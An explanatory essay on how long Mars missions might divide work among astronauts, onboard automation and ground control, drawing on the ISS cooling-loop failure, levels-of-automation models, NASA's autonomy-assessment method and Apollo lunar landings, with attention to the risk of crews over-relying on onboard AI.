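# Dividing work between astronauts and automation on long space missions, and the risk of relying too much on onboard AI

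## What has to be decided, and why is it harder far from Earth?

In human spaceflight, function allocation means deciding which jobs go to the astronauts, which to automatic systems aboard the spacecraft and which to teams on Earth, and who may overrule whom. Since the first crewed flights, engineers have been able to leave most of the difficult work to ground control, the teams that monitor the spacecraft, advise the crew and send commands. A crew bound for Mars will be too far away for much of that help to arrive in time, so about four astronauts and their onboard software will have to do the work instead.

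A *function* is any job the mission needs done, such as detecting a leak or steering a docking, whether a person or a machine does it. *Automation* is any machine system that performs a function a person could do or once did, from a thermostat-like controller to an AI system. *Onboard AI* is the part of that automation that uses learned models, including language models, to monitor, diagnose, advise or act. An *anomaly* is a departure from the spacecraft's expected behaviour that may need a response. *Safing* is an automatic, pre-approved action that puts a system into a safe state before anyone has diagnosed the fault. *Over-reliance* is depending on automation more than its performance in the situation justifies. Heavy use is not over-reliance if the automation performs well enough to justify it, as when a crew leaves the cabin temperature to a good controller for two years.

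### The Cooling Loop A failure

The International Space Station cools its electronics through two loops, A and B, described in *ISS managers mull coolant system repair options* (Harwood, 2013). Water carries heat from equipment inside the modules to heat exchangers, which transfer it to ammonia flowing through pipes outside the hull. Pumps push the ammonia to large radiators, which release the heat into space. If the ammonia comes back too cold, it can freeze the water in the heat exchangers, so a flow control valve in each pump module mixes in ammonia from a second supply to keep the lines warm enough.

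On 11 December 2013 the ammonia in loop A fell below its temperature limit and the station's computers shut the loop down. This automatic response, called safing, worked as intended, but it left roughly half the station's equipment at risk of overheating. *Extreme Problem Solving II*, a 2022 paper by Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, led from NASA's Ames Research Center, reconstructs what people did next. The flight controller responsible for thermal control began assessing the shutdown as soon as the alarms sounded, and within minutes ground control had started a time-limited procedure to recover the pump. Other controllers worked out which critical systems to move to backup cooling and which they could safely power down. Half an hour in, they realised that the loop was still colder than it should have been, although they had commanded the valve to bypass cooling completely. The pump was running,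 but the valve was not responding correctly. Engineers in the Mission Evaluation Room, who support the flight controllers, began going through the valve's history and manufacturing data, which were available only on the ground.

Controllers had told the astronauts what was happening and asked them to keep to the day's plan. According to NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2013) for 11 December, three of them trained for the arrival of a cargo craft, two repacked bags in the airlock, and one examined damaged teeth on a treadmill belt. They helped power down equipment after finishing their scheduled work.

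Resolving the failure took 12 days of round-the-clock work. The valve was outside the hull where nobody could see it, so engineers had to infer its position from temperatures and flow rates. They tried many workarounds from the ground. NASA reported on 17 December that the flight control team had developed new tools for finer control of a different valve, hoping to use it to regulate the temperature. Astronauts eventually replaced the whole pump module by spacewalk. NASA expected the loop to be back in full use on Christmas Day, according to CBS News' *Realtime coverage of U.S. EVA-25*.

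On the day of the shutdown, NASA said that "at no time was the crew or the station itself in any danger" (*NASA Statement on Space Station Cooling Loop Shut Down*, reproduced by SpaceRef, 2013). A later inquiry, recounted in NASA's *ISS Columbus Heat Exchanger Close Call Investigation Case Study*, found that engineers had spent several days on the valve while nobody recognised that a heat exchanger serving the European laboratory module was cooling towards the freezing point of water. Ice could have ruptured the exchanger and let high-pressure ammonia into the cabin. The crew could not have cleaned up the ammonia and would have had to abandon the American segment of the station.

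The ground team is a strong but imperfect benchmark. Dozens of experts with live data missed a falling temperature because they were paying attention to something else. Machines are well suited to watching every reading patiently, so the case supports better automated monitoring as much as it supports human ingenuity.

### The same failure on the way to Mars

Parisi, McTigue and colleagues then applied the same sequence of events to a flight to Mars, with a crew of four and a signal delay of 20 minutes each way. Ground control would learn of the shutdown 20 minutes after it happened, and its reply would reach the crew at minute 40 at the earliest. In the real event, controllers had restarted the pump and discovered the valve problem by about minute 30.

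The crew would therefore have to make sense of more than 30 alarms from several systems and start the pump recovery almost at once. *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* (Parisi, Panontin and colleagues, 2023) assigns two astronauts to restart the pump, one working through the procedure and the other checking, as controllers do in Mission Control. Their two crewmates decide which equipment to switch off and which to move to backup cooling. This occupies all four astronauts, but somebody must also exchange delayed messages with Earth, and somebody must test the valve by hand when the loop keeps getting colder. Ground controllers would not send the test commands themselves, because that would be what they call "commanding in the blind", changing the state of a vehicle they could see only as it was 20 minutes earlier.

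The diagnosis is dangerous because equipment overheats with the pump off, but running the pump with the valve stuck open circulates dangerously cold ammonia, which may freeze a heat exchanger. A crew that took the bypass command as proof of the valve's position would think the loop was safe while it moved towards an ammonia leak. Even if the crew got all of this right, it would still have to replace the pump on a spacewalk, which astronauts have so far done with controllers talking to them constantly.

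This version is a timeline on paper, and no real crew has tried it. The researchers call it optimistic because the astronauts find the fault and finish the recovery in time. It shows what work would fall to four people, but only simulation could measure how often they would manage it.

### Who does what today

In *NASA'S Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture*, Buckland, Parisi and colleagues divide the response to an anomaly into four steps: detect it, diagnose it, decide on an intervention, and carry out the intervention. Ground control leads all four steps for the space station.

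To detect problems, more than 80 experts with over 600 years of combined experience on their particular systems watch telemetry, the stream of measurements that the spacecraft sends home, each day. Astronauts typically have no access to the same data because nobody expects them to monitor it. To diagnose a problem, engineers on Earth propose causes and test them one after another. The crew performs any test that must be done by hand, under direction from Earth. For other tests, controllers may operate the vehicle without the crew being aware of it.

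A large engineering team also chooses the intervention, comparing the options by risk, benefit, cost and crew time. Supply ships give the team more time to decide. For instance, if an oxygen leak threatens the reserves, NASA can send more oxygen. Controllers carry out some repairs entirely by remote command. When astronauts do the work, controllers follow live and often read the steps aloud. The crew commonly stops partway through a procedure to wait for teams on the ground to agree on the next step.

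In the Loop A response, automation only detected a temperature outside its limit and put the loop in a safe state. People diagnosed the problem, decided what to do and replaced the pump. The work at each step could be divided differently, and designers classify the possible divisions by level and stage of automation.

### What distance takes away

Mars is on average 140 million miles from Earth, and NASA's *Human Health and Performance* (2023) gives a one-way communication delay of up to 22 minutes. A question and its answer can therefore take 44 minutes to travel, plus the time people on Earth need to think. The Ames researchers use rounder figures of 20 and 40 minutes. Wu's *When Earth Is A Pale Blue Dot*, a 2025 presentation from the same group at Ames, adds that there will also be blackouts, when no messages get through.

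Ground control becomes less useful gradually as the communication delay grows. Parisi, Panontin and colleagues reviewed real anomalies from Apollo and the space station to build a rough scale of the delays at which each kind of help would have come too late.

| Round-trip delay | Work that passes from ground control to the crew |
|---|---|
| Near zero (space station) | None; the ground keeps near-full command |
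| About 3 seconds (Apollo) | Piloting, and other work that needs direct hand control |
| 5 to 10 seconds | Complex tasks without effective live oversight |
| 1 to 5 minutes | Some time-critical decisions, such as restarting a vital system |
| About 10 minutes or more | Managing the vehicle's state and the immediate response to unforeseen anomalies |

They describe the thresholds as notional, and no crewed mission has provided data on delays longer than three seconds. Still, it is hard to dispute that longer delays limit how much controllers can help in an emergency. During the Apollo 13 emergency, controllers believed the crew had 18 minutes of power left in a fuel cell. In that time the astronauts had to start up the lunar module and transfer the navigation data, and the transfer alone normally took about 20 minutes. Controllers shortened the procedure as they went and dictated it over the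 radio while the crew read each step back. If the crew had been near Mars at its farthest from Earth, the 18 minutes would have run out before their first call for help arrived.

How much the delay matters depends on the *time to effect*, the time between the start of a fault and irreversible harm. Engineers on Earth can still handle a fault that will do no damage for a month, and the Ames group expects planning and analysis to stay there. In the Loop A failure, the pump restart could not have waited 40 minutes for advice, but engineers on Earth could have done much of the 12-day investigation despite the delay, provided the crew did the hands-on tests. Wu and Vera (2020) expect the loss of ground control's help to matter most in roughly the first hour after an event, when its broad expertise now protects a crew most.

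Distance also limits evacuation and resupply. Station crews can evacuate within hours, and cargo ships bring them parts. In December 2013, the station already had three spares for its 780-pound pump module stored on its truss. A Mars crew will have few spares and almost no chance of turning back. In a study for the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, Valinia estimates that the crew will spend up to 1,000 days in space. Buckland and colleagues conclude that such a crew will have to repair a failed component where a station crew would replace the entire unit.

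Studies in this literature repeatedly compare 80 experts on the ground with four generalists in the crew, though counts of the experts vary. Wu puts the number of available specialists at more than 85. Gore, Vera and colleagues (2021) write of a ground crew of "40+" in *Risk of Inadequate Human-System Integration Architecture*, NASA's evidence report on the subject. They found from interviews that up to about 40 people respond immediately when an unexplained fault threatens the crew or the mission. Another team often joins them but takes three to four hours to assemble. Whether the ratio is ten to one or twenty to one, four crew members cannot each specialize in five or six of the 22 console disciplines that the 80 experts cover.

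### How often a crew would need the help

NASA's Human System Risk Board tracks about 30 risks to people in space. One is the "risk of adverse outcomes due to inadequate human-systems integration architecture". The architecture is the way a mission's crew, engineered systems, ground experts, data and displays are organized to work together. The danger is that a crew with less support from Earth will fail to respond adequately to an unforeseen critical malfunction, or will miss a serious error in a procedure. Buckland and colleagues report that the board rates this risk red, meaning high, for Mars missions and for lunar missions longer than 30 days.

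The rating is based largely on how often such malfunctions have happened. The station averaged 1.7 significant anomalies a year that needed urgent diagnosis by ground experts over its lifetime, and three to four a year in its early "burn-in" phase. On 10 of the 11 crewed Apollo missions, the crew had significant anomalies and relied heavily on ground experts in real time. Wu bases the station's average on 33 urgent vehicle incidents, and counts 35 significant incidents across Apollo, about three a mission.

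At 1.7 urgent anomalies a year, a mission of two and a half years can expect 4.25. If they arrive independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−4.25), or about 98.6%. The same formula gives 13% for a 30-day mission, which fits NASA's statement that the likelihood exceeds 10% even on short flights.

A mission is almost certain to have at least one urgent anomaly, but the danger also depends on how well the crew can deal with it. A crew that could resolve every anomaly would have little to fear from four. Suppose, for illustration, that a crew resolves each urgent anomaly with probability 95%. Over the mission, it would still have about a 19% chance of failing to resolve at least one. At 99%, that chance drops to about 4%. The case for onboard help depends on how reliably real crews would resolve anomalies, which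 nobody knows. NASA has good records of how often anomalies occur but very little evidence of how a crew alone would cope with them. Gore and colleagues report that no one had systematically measured how performance changes when ground support shrinks, and they describe spaceflight evidence for the risk as lacking.

The rate of urgent malfunctions is less certain than the figure of 1.7 a year suggests. Gore and colleagues quote that figure, but elsewhere in the same report they describe a database of station problems from 2002 to 2019 in which they found 35 high-priority malfunctions of vehicle systems. Of these, 18 required an urgent response, or about one a year. At that rate, the expected number falls to 2.5 and the chance of at least one falls to about 92%. At least one emergency is still very likely, but the number designers should plan for falls by nearly half.

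A Mars ship's rate could be lower or higher than a station's. The station grew from two modules to 14 elements (NASA, 2018), and a smaller vehicle has fewer pumps and valves to fail. Some of the station's early troubles also presumably came from assembling it in orbit. But a Mars ship will be new when it leaves, so the station's burn-in rate may describe it better than the lifetime average. At three to four events a year, the expected number over two and a half years is between 7.5 and 10. Apollo suggests that a small spacecraft can still have significant problems, even on flights of less than two weeks, although its hardware dated from the 1960s and "significant" on Apollo need not mean the same as "urgent" on the station. The 1.7 figure mainly suggests that a long mission should expect several such events.

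NASA has since renamed the risk. *Risk of Adverse Mission Outcomes Due to Earth Independent Human-Systems Operations*, a NASA page last updated in September 2025, describes the same danger: without the present level of ground support, a crew may be unable to respond to unanticipated critical malfunctions. Parisi, Panontin and colleagues were still reporting a red rating in 2023, but the page gives no colour, so it doesn't show whether that rating has changed.

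### Why automation is both needed and a hazard

Current plans for Mars have a crew of four to six, far fewer than the 70 or more that the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun proposed. He modelled his expedition on Antarctic explorers, who had to bring their own experts because nobody could reach them. There is also little room to train a small crew far more thoroughly. Wu gives the present ratio as ten months of training for each month of a mission, which would come to 25 years for a 30-month flight. Flight operations experts consider two years the most that a Mars crew should spend training for its assigned flight.

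That leaves machines to take over much of what the ground does now, especially monitoring. Buckland and colleagues expect the crew and intelligent onboard systems to do essentially all the monitoring needed to catch critical events in time. They do not expect AI to replace human problem-solving. Gore and colleagues went further in 2021 and wrote that AI systems "will not be able to provide actual problem-solving", but they were judging the technology of the time. In 2025, Wu listed building systems that can solve novel, unanticipated problems as a challenge for developers, which leaves the possibility open. Until someone demonstrates such a system aboard a spacecraft, astronauts remain the last resort for faults that designers did not foresee.

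The crew cannot do without automation, but as the last resort, they must be ready to act when it fails. Depending on it may weaken their ability to do so, because they get little practice at monitoring or first response if software does both for months. NASA's 2023 white paper warns that astronauts who train for years before a mission may not retain all of their training. Wu notes earlier findings that automation designed with too little thought for how people would work with it can add to their workload and make their tasks more complex, especially when something has gone wrong.

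## How do designers decide which tasks go to people and which to machines?

Because automation is both necessary and risky for a Mars crew, designers must choose carefully which functions to automate. For a long time they had no agreed way of choosing. When NASA was planning a permanent space station, von Tiesenhausen (1982) found no systematic method in wide use. In *An Approach Toward Function Allocation Between Humans and Machines*, he complained that engineers had made such decisions "more often unconsciously and unrecorded" than deliberately. Engineers did have a list from 1951, which much of the later work disputes.

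### Comparing people with machines

The list comes from a report on the future of air traffic control, edited by the American psychologist Paul Fitts. It names six abilities in which people appeared to surpass the machines of the day and five in which machines appeared to be better.

| People do better at | Machines do better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
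| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Designers who took the Fitts list literally would assign each function to people or machines, whichever perform it better. The division of work in the Loop A failure roughly fits that rule. Computers compared temperatures with limits and shut the loop down, and people worked out why it stayed cold.

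Several entries in the Fitts list are out of date. It assigns long-term information storage and inductive reasoning to people, but computers are now the better choice for storing large amounts of information for years, and machine learning is a form of inductive reasoning. Fitts and his co-authors expected changes like these, warning that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future".

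De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, recount a more basic objection, which Nehemiah Jordan raised in 1963. Jordan accepted the facts in the list but thought designers should not compare people with machines at all. To compare them, a designer has to describe human work in the terms engineers use for machines, and once a task is described that precisely, someone can eventually build a machine to do it better. The comparison therefore ends with the designer trying to "design the man out of the system". Jordan proposed treating people and machines as complementary instead. In the Loop A failure, a designer following Fitts would ask whether people or machines are better at monitoring temperatures, while one following Jordan would ask how software that monitors every reading could alert engineers busy with a valve that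 a heat exchanger was getting colder.

Fitts came to see the same problem. He wrote in 1962 that if psychologists fully understood how a person performs a function, engineers could presumably build a device to perform it at least as well. He also called his own attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading". According to *Function Allocation for Humans and Automation in the Context of Team Dynamics*, most allocation methods still start by comparing capabilities and treat cost, regulation and workers' health and safety as secondary.

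Some designers automate whatever the technology allows and leave the rest to people, without comparing how well each would do a task. This practice, known as leftover allocation, takes little analysis, but nobody checks whether a person can do the resulting job. The leftover tasks tend to be those that programmers found too difficult to automate, plus the new task of monitoring the automation. On a Mars ship, the crew could spend long stretches monitoring, interrupted by the hardest emergencies of the mission.

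Von Tiesenhausen suggested allocating tasks by the value of the crew's time. He put life support, power and the other systems that keep a station running in one class, and experiments, construction and satellite servicing in another. He argued that people should have only a minor part in the first class, because that work is "unproductive", and a major part in the second, because it is the reason they are aboard. This is a sensible way to get research done on a station that the crew can leave within hours, but on the way to Mars it would give the crew the least practice with the systems that keep them alive.

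### How much to automate, and at which step

Designers who use the Fitts list or leftover allocation tend to assign each function wholly to a person or to a machine. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described a scale of ten ways to share a function between the two. The table applies a later version of their scale to an invented case in which a spacecraft's cooling pump stops and there are several ways to restore cooling.

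| Level | What the computer does | After the pump stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | An astronaut works out what to do and does it |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The screen shows every workable combination of pumps and valves |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows the best three |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen recommends pump B |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | Pump B starts when an astronaut presses a button |
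| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Pump B starts after 60 seconds unless an astronaut stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Pump B starts and a message appears |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Pump B starts, and the change is in a log |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if the computer chooses to | A message appears only if the program rates the change as important |
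| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | Pump B starts with no message and no way to intervene |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters a great deal to a small crew, because everyone may be asleep when the computer suggests starting the pump. At level 5 the pump stays off until somebody approves, but at level 6 it starts unless somebody objects in time, even if the suggestion is mistaken.

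The scale mainly covers choosing an action and carrying it out. It leaves open who notices the fault and who works out its cause. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with this by dividing a function into four stages:

1. Acquiring information: sensing, monitoring and bringing readings to someone's attention.
2. Analysing information: processing it, making predictions and working out what it means.
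3. Selecting a decision: choosing what to do.
4. Carrying out the action.

These stages correspond closely to the detection, diagnosis, decision and intervention steps of an anomaly response. A designer can set a different level of automation at each one. A smoke alarm is highly automated at the first stage, and people handle the other three. A medical program that recommends a treatment may automate much of the first three stages but be unable to give a drug.

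Under this model, designers first judge a proposed level of automation by its likely effects on people's workload, their awareness of the situation, how carefully they check the machine, and which skills they lose. They then consider the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. Researchers also combine stage and level into a single *degree of automation*, which rises as the machine does more of the work from sensing to acting and has more authority at each stage. Experimenters use this measure to study how people cope when automation fails.

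### NASA's method for a crewed vehicle

These models describe the options but don't include a way to choose among them. *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy* (Proud, Hart and Mrozinski, 2003) presents a way to choose one for each function of a crewed spacecraft. The three worked at NASA's Johnson Space Center on flight-management software for the Orbital Space Plane, which NASA never built. They wanted to know how autonomous to make a machine, but the researchers they had read mostly tested how autonomous a finished one was.

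They first sorted functions into four types: observe, orient, decide and act. These terms come from the military strategist John Boyd, and they roughly match the four stages above. Each type has its own scale from 1, where a person has full responsibility, to 8, where the computer does. At levels 1 and 2 the person does the main work, and at levels 3 to 5 the computer works with a person involved. From level 6 up, the computer works independently, and the person gradually loses information and the power to override. On the "act" scale, for example, the computer waits for approval at level 3. At level 6 it acts, informs the crew and lets them override it afterwards, and at level 8 it allows no human interaction.

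To find the right level, engineers answer 35 questions about each function, mostly on a five-point scale. The first half concerns trust. Engineers judge how well developers can design for every possibility, how likely an unforeseen situation is, how easily a person can understand the function, and whether a person overriding the computer could find a better answer. The second half concerns costs and benefits, including lines of code, the amount of testing, the time available for the decision, the danger to the crew, and how boring the task would be for a person. A high rating favours automation on some questions and counts against it on others, which makes it harder to steer the form towards a preferred result.

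A spreadsheet weights the answers and produces two numbers, a trust limit and a cost-benefit limit. The recommended level is the lower of the two:

level = min(trust limit, cost-benefit limit)

An early version combined everything into one score. The team split it into trust and cost-benefit because savings are no use if operators won't trust the system, and a trusted system may still be too expensive to be worth building. Designers can also use the two scores to decide what to improve. They can run more tests and train the users if trust is lower, or look for a cheaper design if cost-benefit is lower.

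Proud and colleagues published results for 137 functions. Watching for a reason to abort on the launch pad had a cost-benefit limit of 7.38 and a trust limit of 4.00, so its result was the lower figure, 4.00. Commanding an engine burn during ascent had the highest result, 6.87. The average was about 5.5 for ascent functions and 4.2 for functions in orbit. This difference makes sense because some decisions during ascent must happen faster than a person can respond.

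The lowest result, 2.88, was for diagnosing the impact of a degraded system in orbit. Its trust limit was higher, at 4.71, so the low result was due to cost and benefit. In 2003 diagnostic software was expensive to write and verify, and a crew in orbit had time and a large ground team to help. A Mars crew would have much less help, so it would benefit more from automated diagnosis. The form could not have captured this directly because it had no questions about dividing work between the ground and the spacecraft, which the team listed as a later addition.

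The exact scores deserve little weight because the team had not yet calibrated the tool, so a result of 5 did not necessarily correspond to level 5 on the scale. The problem is visible in the printed results, where 29 of the 30 "observe" functions have a trust limit of exactly 4.00, regardless of what they observe. The team also reported that "decide" functions tended to be the least autonomous in each phase of flight, but during ascent they average about 5.7, compared with 4.0 for the "observe" functions.

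A more serious gap for anyone worried about over-reliance is that no question covers whether people might trust a function too much. Several measure whether people will accept it, including how familiar its output will feel, so a system could gain authority partly because crews like it. Learned models would do badly on other questions, though, because the form gives neural networks as an example of something hard to understand and rules out high automation for functions that can give different outputs from the same inputs.

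NASA later used a version of the tool under the name FLOAAT. *Methodology for prototyping increased levels of automation for spacecraft rendezvous functions* describes its use for the Crew Exploration Vehicle, the planned successor to the Space Shuttle.

Proud and colleagues concluded that complete autonomy is often impractical, and that designers should stop classifying whole systems as either autonomous or not. Watson, Johnson and Trevino hold in *System Engineering of Autonomous Space Vehicles* that crews more than five light minutes from Earth need "fully autonomous systems", because a few people cannot manage a large spacecraft. These positions seem to conflict, but a vehicle can be independent of Earth and still depend on its crew for many functions. Assigning a level of autonomy to each function would show how much the two positions differ.

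Researchers are still proposing scales that rate the autonomy of whole vehicles. *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) proposes six levels, from 0 to 5. A level 0 satellite can put itself into a safe mode but relies on the ground for everything else. At level 1 it reports on its own condition, and at level 2 it also forecasts risks and proposes remedies. At level 3 it begins to handle faults without approval. A level 4 satellite carries out mission plans and reports the results, and a level 5 satellite also sets its own mission parameters. A second paper by Baker and Phillips, *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025), extends the idea to groups of satellites and to ground stations. The scale gives lawmakers and the public a simple vocabulary, as Baker and Phillips intended, but it is less useful for designing a crewed ship. It does not account for a crew, and a single number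 cannot show that a vehicle diagnoses faults well but is not allowed to act on them.

### A failing carbon dioxide scrubber

A hypothetical fault shows what these choices mean for a crew. Suppose a ship has a main scrubber and a spare, each of which draws cabin air through a material that absorbs carbon dioxide, and a stuck valve deprives the main one of air. Four people exhale roughly four kilograms of carbon dioxide a day. In a sealed cabin of 100 cubic metres with no scrubbing, the concentration would rise by about 0.1 percentage points an hour and pass 2% within a day, enough to cause headaches and breathlessness. The crew would have time to exchange messages with Earth, but not to wait days for an investigation.

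Garcia-Galan, Uckun and colleagues, engineers at Honeywell and NASA's Ames Research Center, describe a range of ways onboard software could help with such a fault. It could direct the crew's attention to the problem, diagnose it and prescribe a procedure, lead the crew through the steps, or perform some or all of them itself. Here are two ways to divide the work, towards opposite ends of that range.

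| Stage | Crew-led | Software-led |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Screens show carbon dioxide, fan speed and valve commands; an alarm sounds at a fixed limit | Software checks every reading for unusual trends and shows the crew one overall status |
| Analysing it | An astronaut tests possible causes: the valve, the fan, a faulty sensor | Software matches the readings to a known pattern, a worn-out absorbent bed |
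| Selecting a decision | The crew choose between freeing the valve, starting the spare and opening emergency canisters | Software selects the spare |
| Carrying out the action | An astronaut sends the commands or opens the panel | Software starts the spare, then informs the crew |

In the crew-led case, the astronauts know what state the system is in because they put it there, and each failed test rules out a cause. But they may start late. If the gas rises slowly while everyone is asleep, the alarm will sound only when it reaches the limit. The four astronauts will then have to diagnose the fault while tired, and the gas may already be giving them headaches.

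The software-led system acts at the first unusual trend, perhaps hours earlier than the crew would. The crew may sleep through the changeover and learn of it when they wake. If the stuck valve affects only the main scrubber, the spare will work even though the software has misidentified the cause. The crew are then better off than if they had been in charge, but they wrongly believe that an absorbent bed has worn out.

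If the valve is in a duct that feeds both scrubbers, the spare also fails and the carbon dioxide starts to rise again. The crew can still open the panel or the canisters, but they must first find out what the software changed and recognise that its explanation was wrong. A single overall status won't help them much with either. They also have less time than a crew that investigated at the first sign of trouble.

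A designer could combine the two allocations. Software could start the spare immediately, since the crew can easily reverse that, and show the crew the raw readings and several possible causes. On NASA's 2003 scales, this design would be about level 6 for acting and level 3 or 4 for orienting, so a single level for the whole scrubber could not describe it.

### Automation changes the work that remains

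Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject the approach of dividing tasks between people and machines. They argue that it relies on substitution, the idea that a machine can take over part of a job without changing the rest. But automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They think designers should stop asking who does what and ask how to make people and machines "get along together".

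For example, if software diagnoses faults in the scrubber, the astronauts have to judge whether its diagnosis is right. They need to know about scrubbers and how the software fails, and they have to make this judgment without the practice they would have gained from diagnosing ordinary faults themselves. Designers who subtract the automated tasks from a list of crew duties would miss these added demands.

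De Winter and Dodou defend the Fitts list. They point out that theories about teamwork between people and machines are hard to test and rarely help an engineer decide whether to automate a particular function. They also show that the 1951 report was less naive than its reputation suggests. It urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over when the machines broke down, and it warned that pilots who relied too much on autopilots might lose some of their skill in manual control. It also distinguished four arrangements, ranging from fully automatic control to human control with help from machines.

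De Winter and Dodou treat the Fitts list as a scientific theory that explains how tasks have already been allocated, and they say it is not meant to guide engineers. This does not answer Dekker and Woods, who object to using the list as a guide. A rule can describe most past decisions correctly and still be a poor way to make the next one, especially if past designers could count on a ground team when their decisions turned out badly.

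But Dekker and Woods go too far in the other direction. Somebody has to decide whether the scrubber software may start the spare without permission, and making people and machines "get along" doesn't settle that. Parasuraman and colleagues had already accepted much of the criticism in 2000, when they wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Designers can therefore divide the tasks and then study how the division changes the work.

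It is less clear whether models of levels and stages can predict those changes. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to comments by Kaber, agree with him that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. All three want fewer artificial experiments and more study of the problems designers face in real workplaces. Designers can use the models to describe an allocation precisely, but this doesn't show that the allocation will work.

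### Coordination, authority and responsibility

Function allocation also creates new work. *Requirements for effective function allocation* (2014), a critical review of the field, separates *taskwork*, which achieves the mission's goals, from *teamwork*, the coordination needed once several people or machines share the tasks. Each person or machine must be able to perform every function it receives, and also to perform all of them together, including the teamwork. The second requirement matters in the paper version of the Loop A failure on the way to Mars, where any of the astronauts could probably write to Earth or test a valve, but all four are already busy.

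Some of these problems appear only when events unfold in real time. *Measuring human-automation function allocation* (Pritchett, Kim and Feigh, 2014) shows how to look for them by simulating an airliner's flight deck during descent. Its measures cover eight issues, including workload, interruptions by the automation, and what happens when conditions reach the limits of what the automation can handle. The paper recommends examining the measures together because improving one can worsen another.

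One of the eight issues is a mismatch between authority and responsibility. Authority means performing a function, and responsibility means having to answer for the outcome. An autopilot has considerable authority over an airliner's path, but the pilots remain responsible for the safety of the flight. Since nobody can hold an autopilot to account, the pilots must watch it closely enough to step in. This monitoring is work, but a chart of who does what may omit it and show only the autopilot flying.

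The software-led scrubber has the same mismatch, because the software selects the response but the commander is responsible for the crew's lives. The mismatch is greatest at the top of the 2003 scales, where the computer displays no information and accepts no override. The commander would then be responsible for decisions that nobody aboard could see or change. Designers can reduce the mismatch by giving the commander the relevant readings and a working override. For simple protective actions, they can instead approve the response before launch, as they do with safing, and accept much of the responsibility themselves. This approach is harder to justify when nobody has reviewed the software's response in advance.

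The 2014 review recommends dividing the tasks between people and machines before engineers create the technology and its displays. A crew cannot take over diagnosing the scrubber if the ship has no sensor on the valve or no screen that shows the sensor's reading.

### Testing an allocation before building the spacecraft

Designers need evidence for early decisions, when there is no spacecraft to test. In *Control Authority Network Analysis Applied to Lunar Outpost Deployment*, Alemany, Morse and Easter (2007) used a mathematical model that splits each decision into seven steps: sensing, summarising, analysing, deciding, confirming, commanding and executing. People or computers, on the ground or in space, can perform most of the steps, so information can take many paths from a sensor to an action. For each path, the model estimates the probability of a correct decision in the time available.

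Designers then put those estimates into a tree of possible events. They multiply the probabilities along each branch to get the probability of that branch, then add up all the branches that end in a given outcome, such as losing the crew. They can reassign one decision from a person to a machine, or the reverse, and see how the total risk changes.

In this model, no path reaches 100% however much time there is, and the best path depends heavily on the time to effect, or how long the decision can wait. The Fitts list leaves this factor out. But Alemany and colleagues had little data. They used best estimates for the inputs and measured time in arbitrary units, so designers cannot use their results to work out how many minutes of delay should move a decision from Earth to the crew.

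Experiments with people can supply better numbers. Chua (2013), in *System Design Considerations for Human-Automation Function Allocation During Lunar Landing*, studied how astronauts choose a landing site during the descent to the Moon. She objected that many existing allocation strategies apply only to normal operations and give little guidance for specific tasks. She ran three such experiments, one with NASA's Astronaut Office, to compare an allocation like Apollo's with a "moderate" one that gave astronauts more automated help. She varied the approach path and included both normal landings and landings with a warning about the lidar, the laser sensor that scans the terrain. She scored the chosen site, its distance from a point of interest and the fuel used, and measured how long the astronauts took to choose and how heavy they found the workload.

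Chua turned the results into a rule-based model of how astronauts choose, including which cues they use and how much weight they give each. She compared the model's choices with those in the experiments and ran it on 1,000 randomly generated landing scenarios. She then used the findings to propose what the automation should do, and what the cockpit should display, in normal and abnormal landings.

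A model like this lets designers test far more landings than astronauts have time to fly. It is most reliable for situations like those in the experiments. Chua built it from the experimental data, so its agreement with those data is only weak evidence that it would predict how astronauts behave with a new display or an unfamiliar failure. Landing also takes only minutes, and a crew can rehearse it in a simulator. To test a division of life-support work between crew and software on the way to Mars in the same way, experimenters would need a crew that had left the work to the software for months before the software failed.

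## How much control have astronauts kept over their spacecraft?

The astronauts in Chua's experiments chose landing sites in a simulator. Real crews have landed on the Moon six times, flown the Space Shuttle back to a runway 133 times and docked with space stations for more than fifty years. In most of these vehicles, software does much of the flying and an astronaut can take over. Astronauts who take over can do much more in some vehicles than in others. NASA and SpaceX disagree about how much control the crew of a lunar lander needs.

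### Apollo's landings

An Apollo lunar module took about twelve minutes to descend from orbit, and its guidance computer flew most of the way. The computer first used the engine to slow the craft, then tipped it upright enough for the commander to see the ground ahead. It also displayed an angle, and the commander sighted along that angle on a scale marked on his window to see where the computer was steering the craft to land. If he disliked the place, he nudged his hand controller to move the target, and the computer steered for the new one.

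Over the last few hundred feet, all six commanders took more control. They tilted the craft with the hand controller to move it horizontally, and used a switch to make it descend faster or slower. The computer adjusted the engine to hold the rate they chose. Neil Armstrong did this on Apollo 11 because the computer was steering toward a field of boulders. He flew past them and landed on clear ground.

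VPK.name's *Отсутствие ручного управления у Starship создаст угрозу американским астронавтам на Луне* argues for manual control and cites Apollo 11 as evidence that a pilot makes landing safer. The argument is sound for that landing, because the lunar module's radar measured height and speed but could not detect boulders, so only a person looking out of the window could avoid them. The other five landings are weaker evidence. No commander used the computer's automatic mode for the final descent, so nobody knows how many of those landings would have failed under it. Modern landers can also carry laser scanners that map the rocks, which reduces the advantage Armstrong had over the computer.

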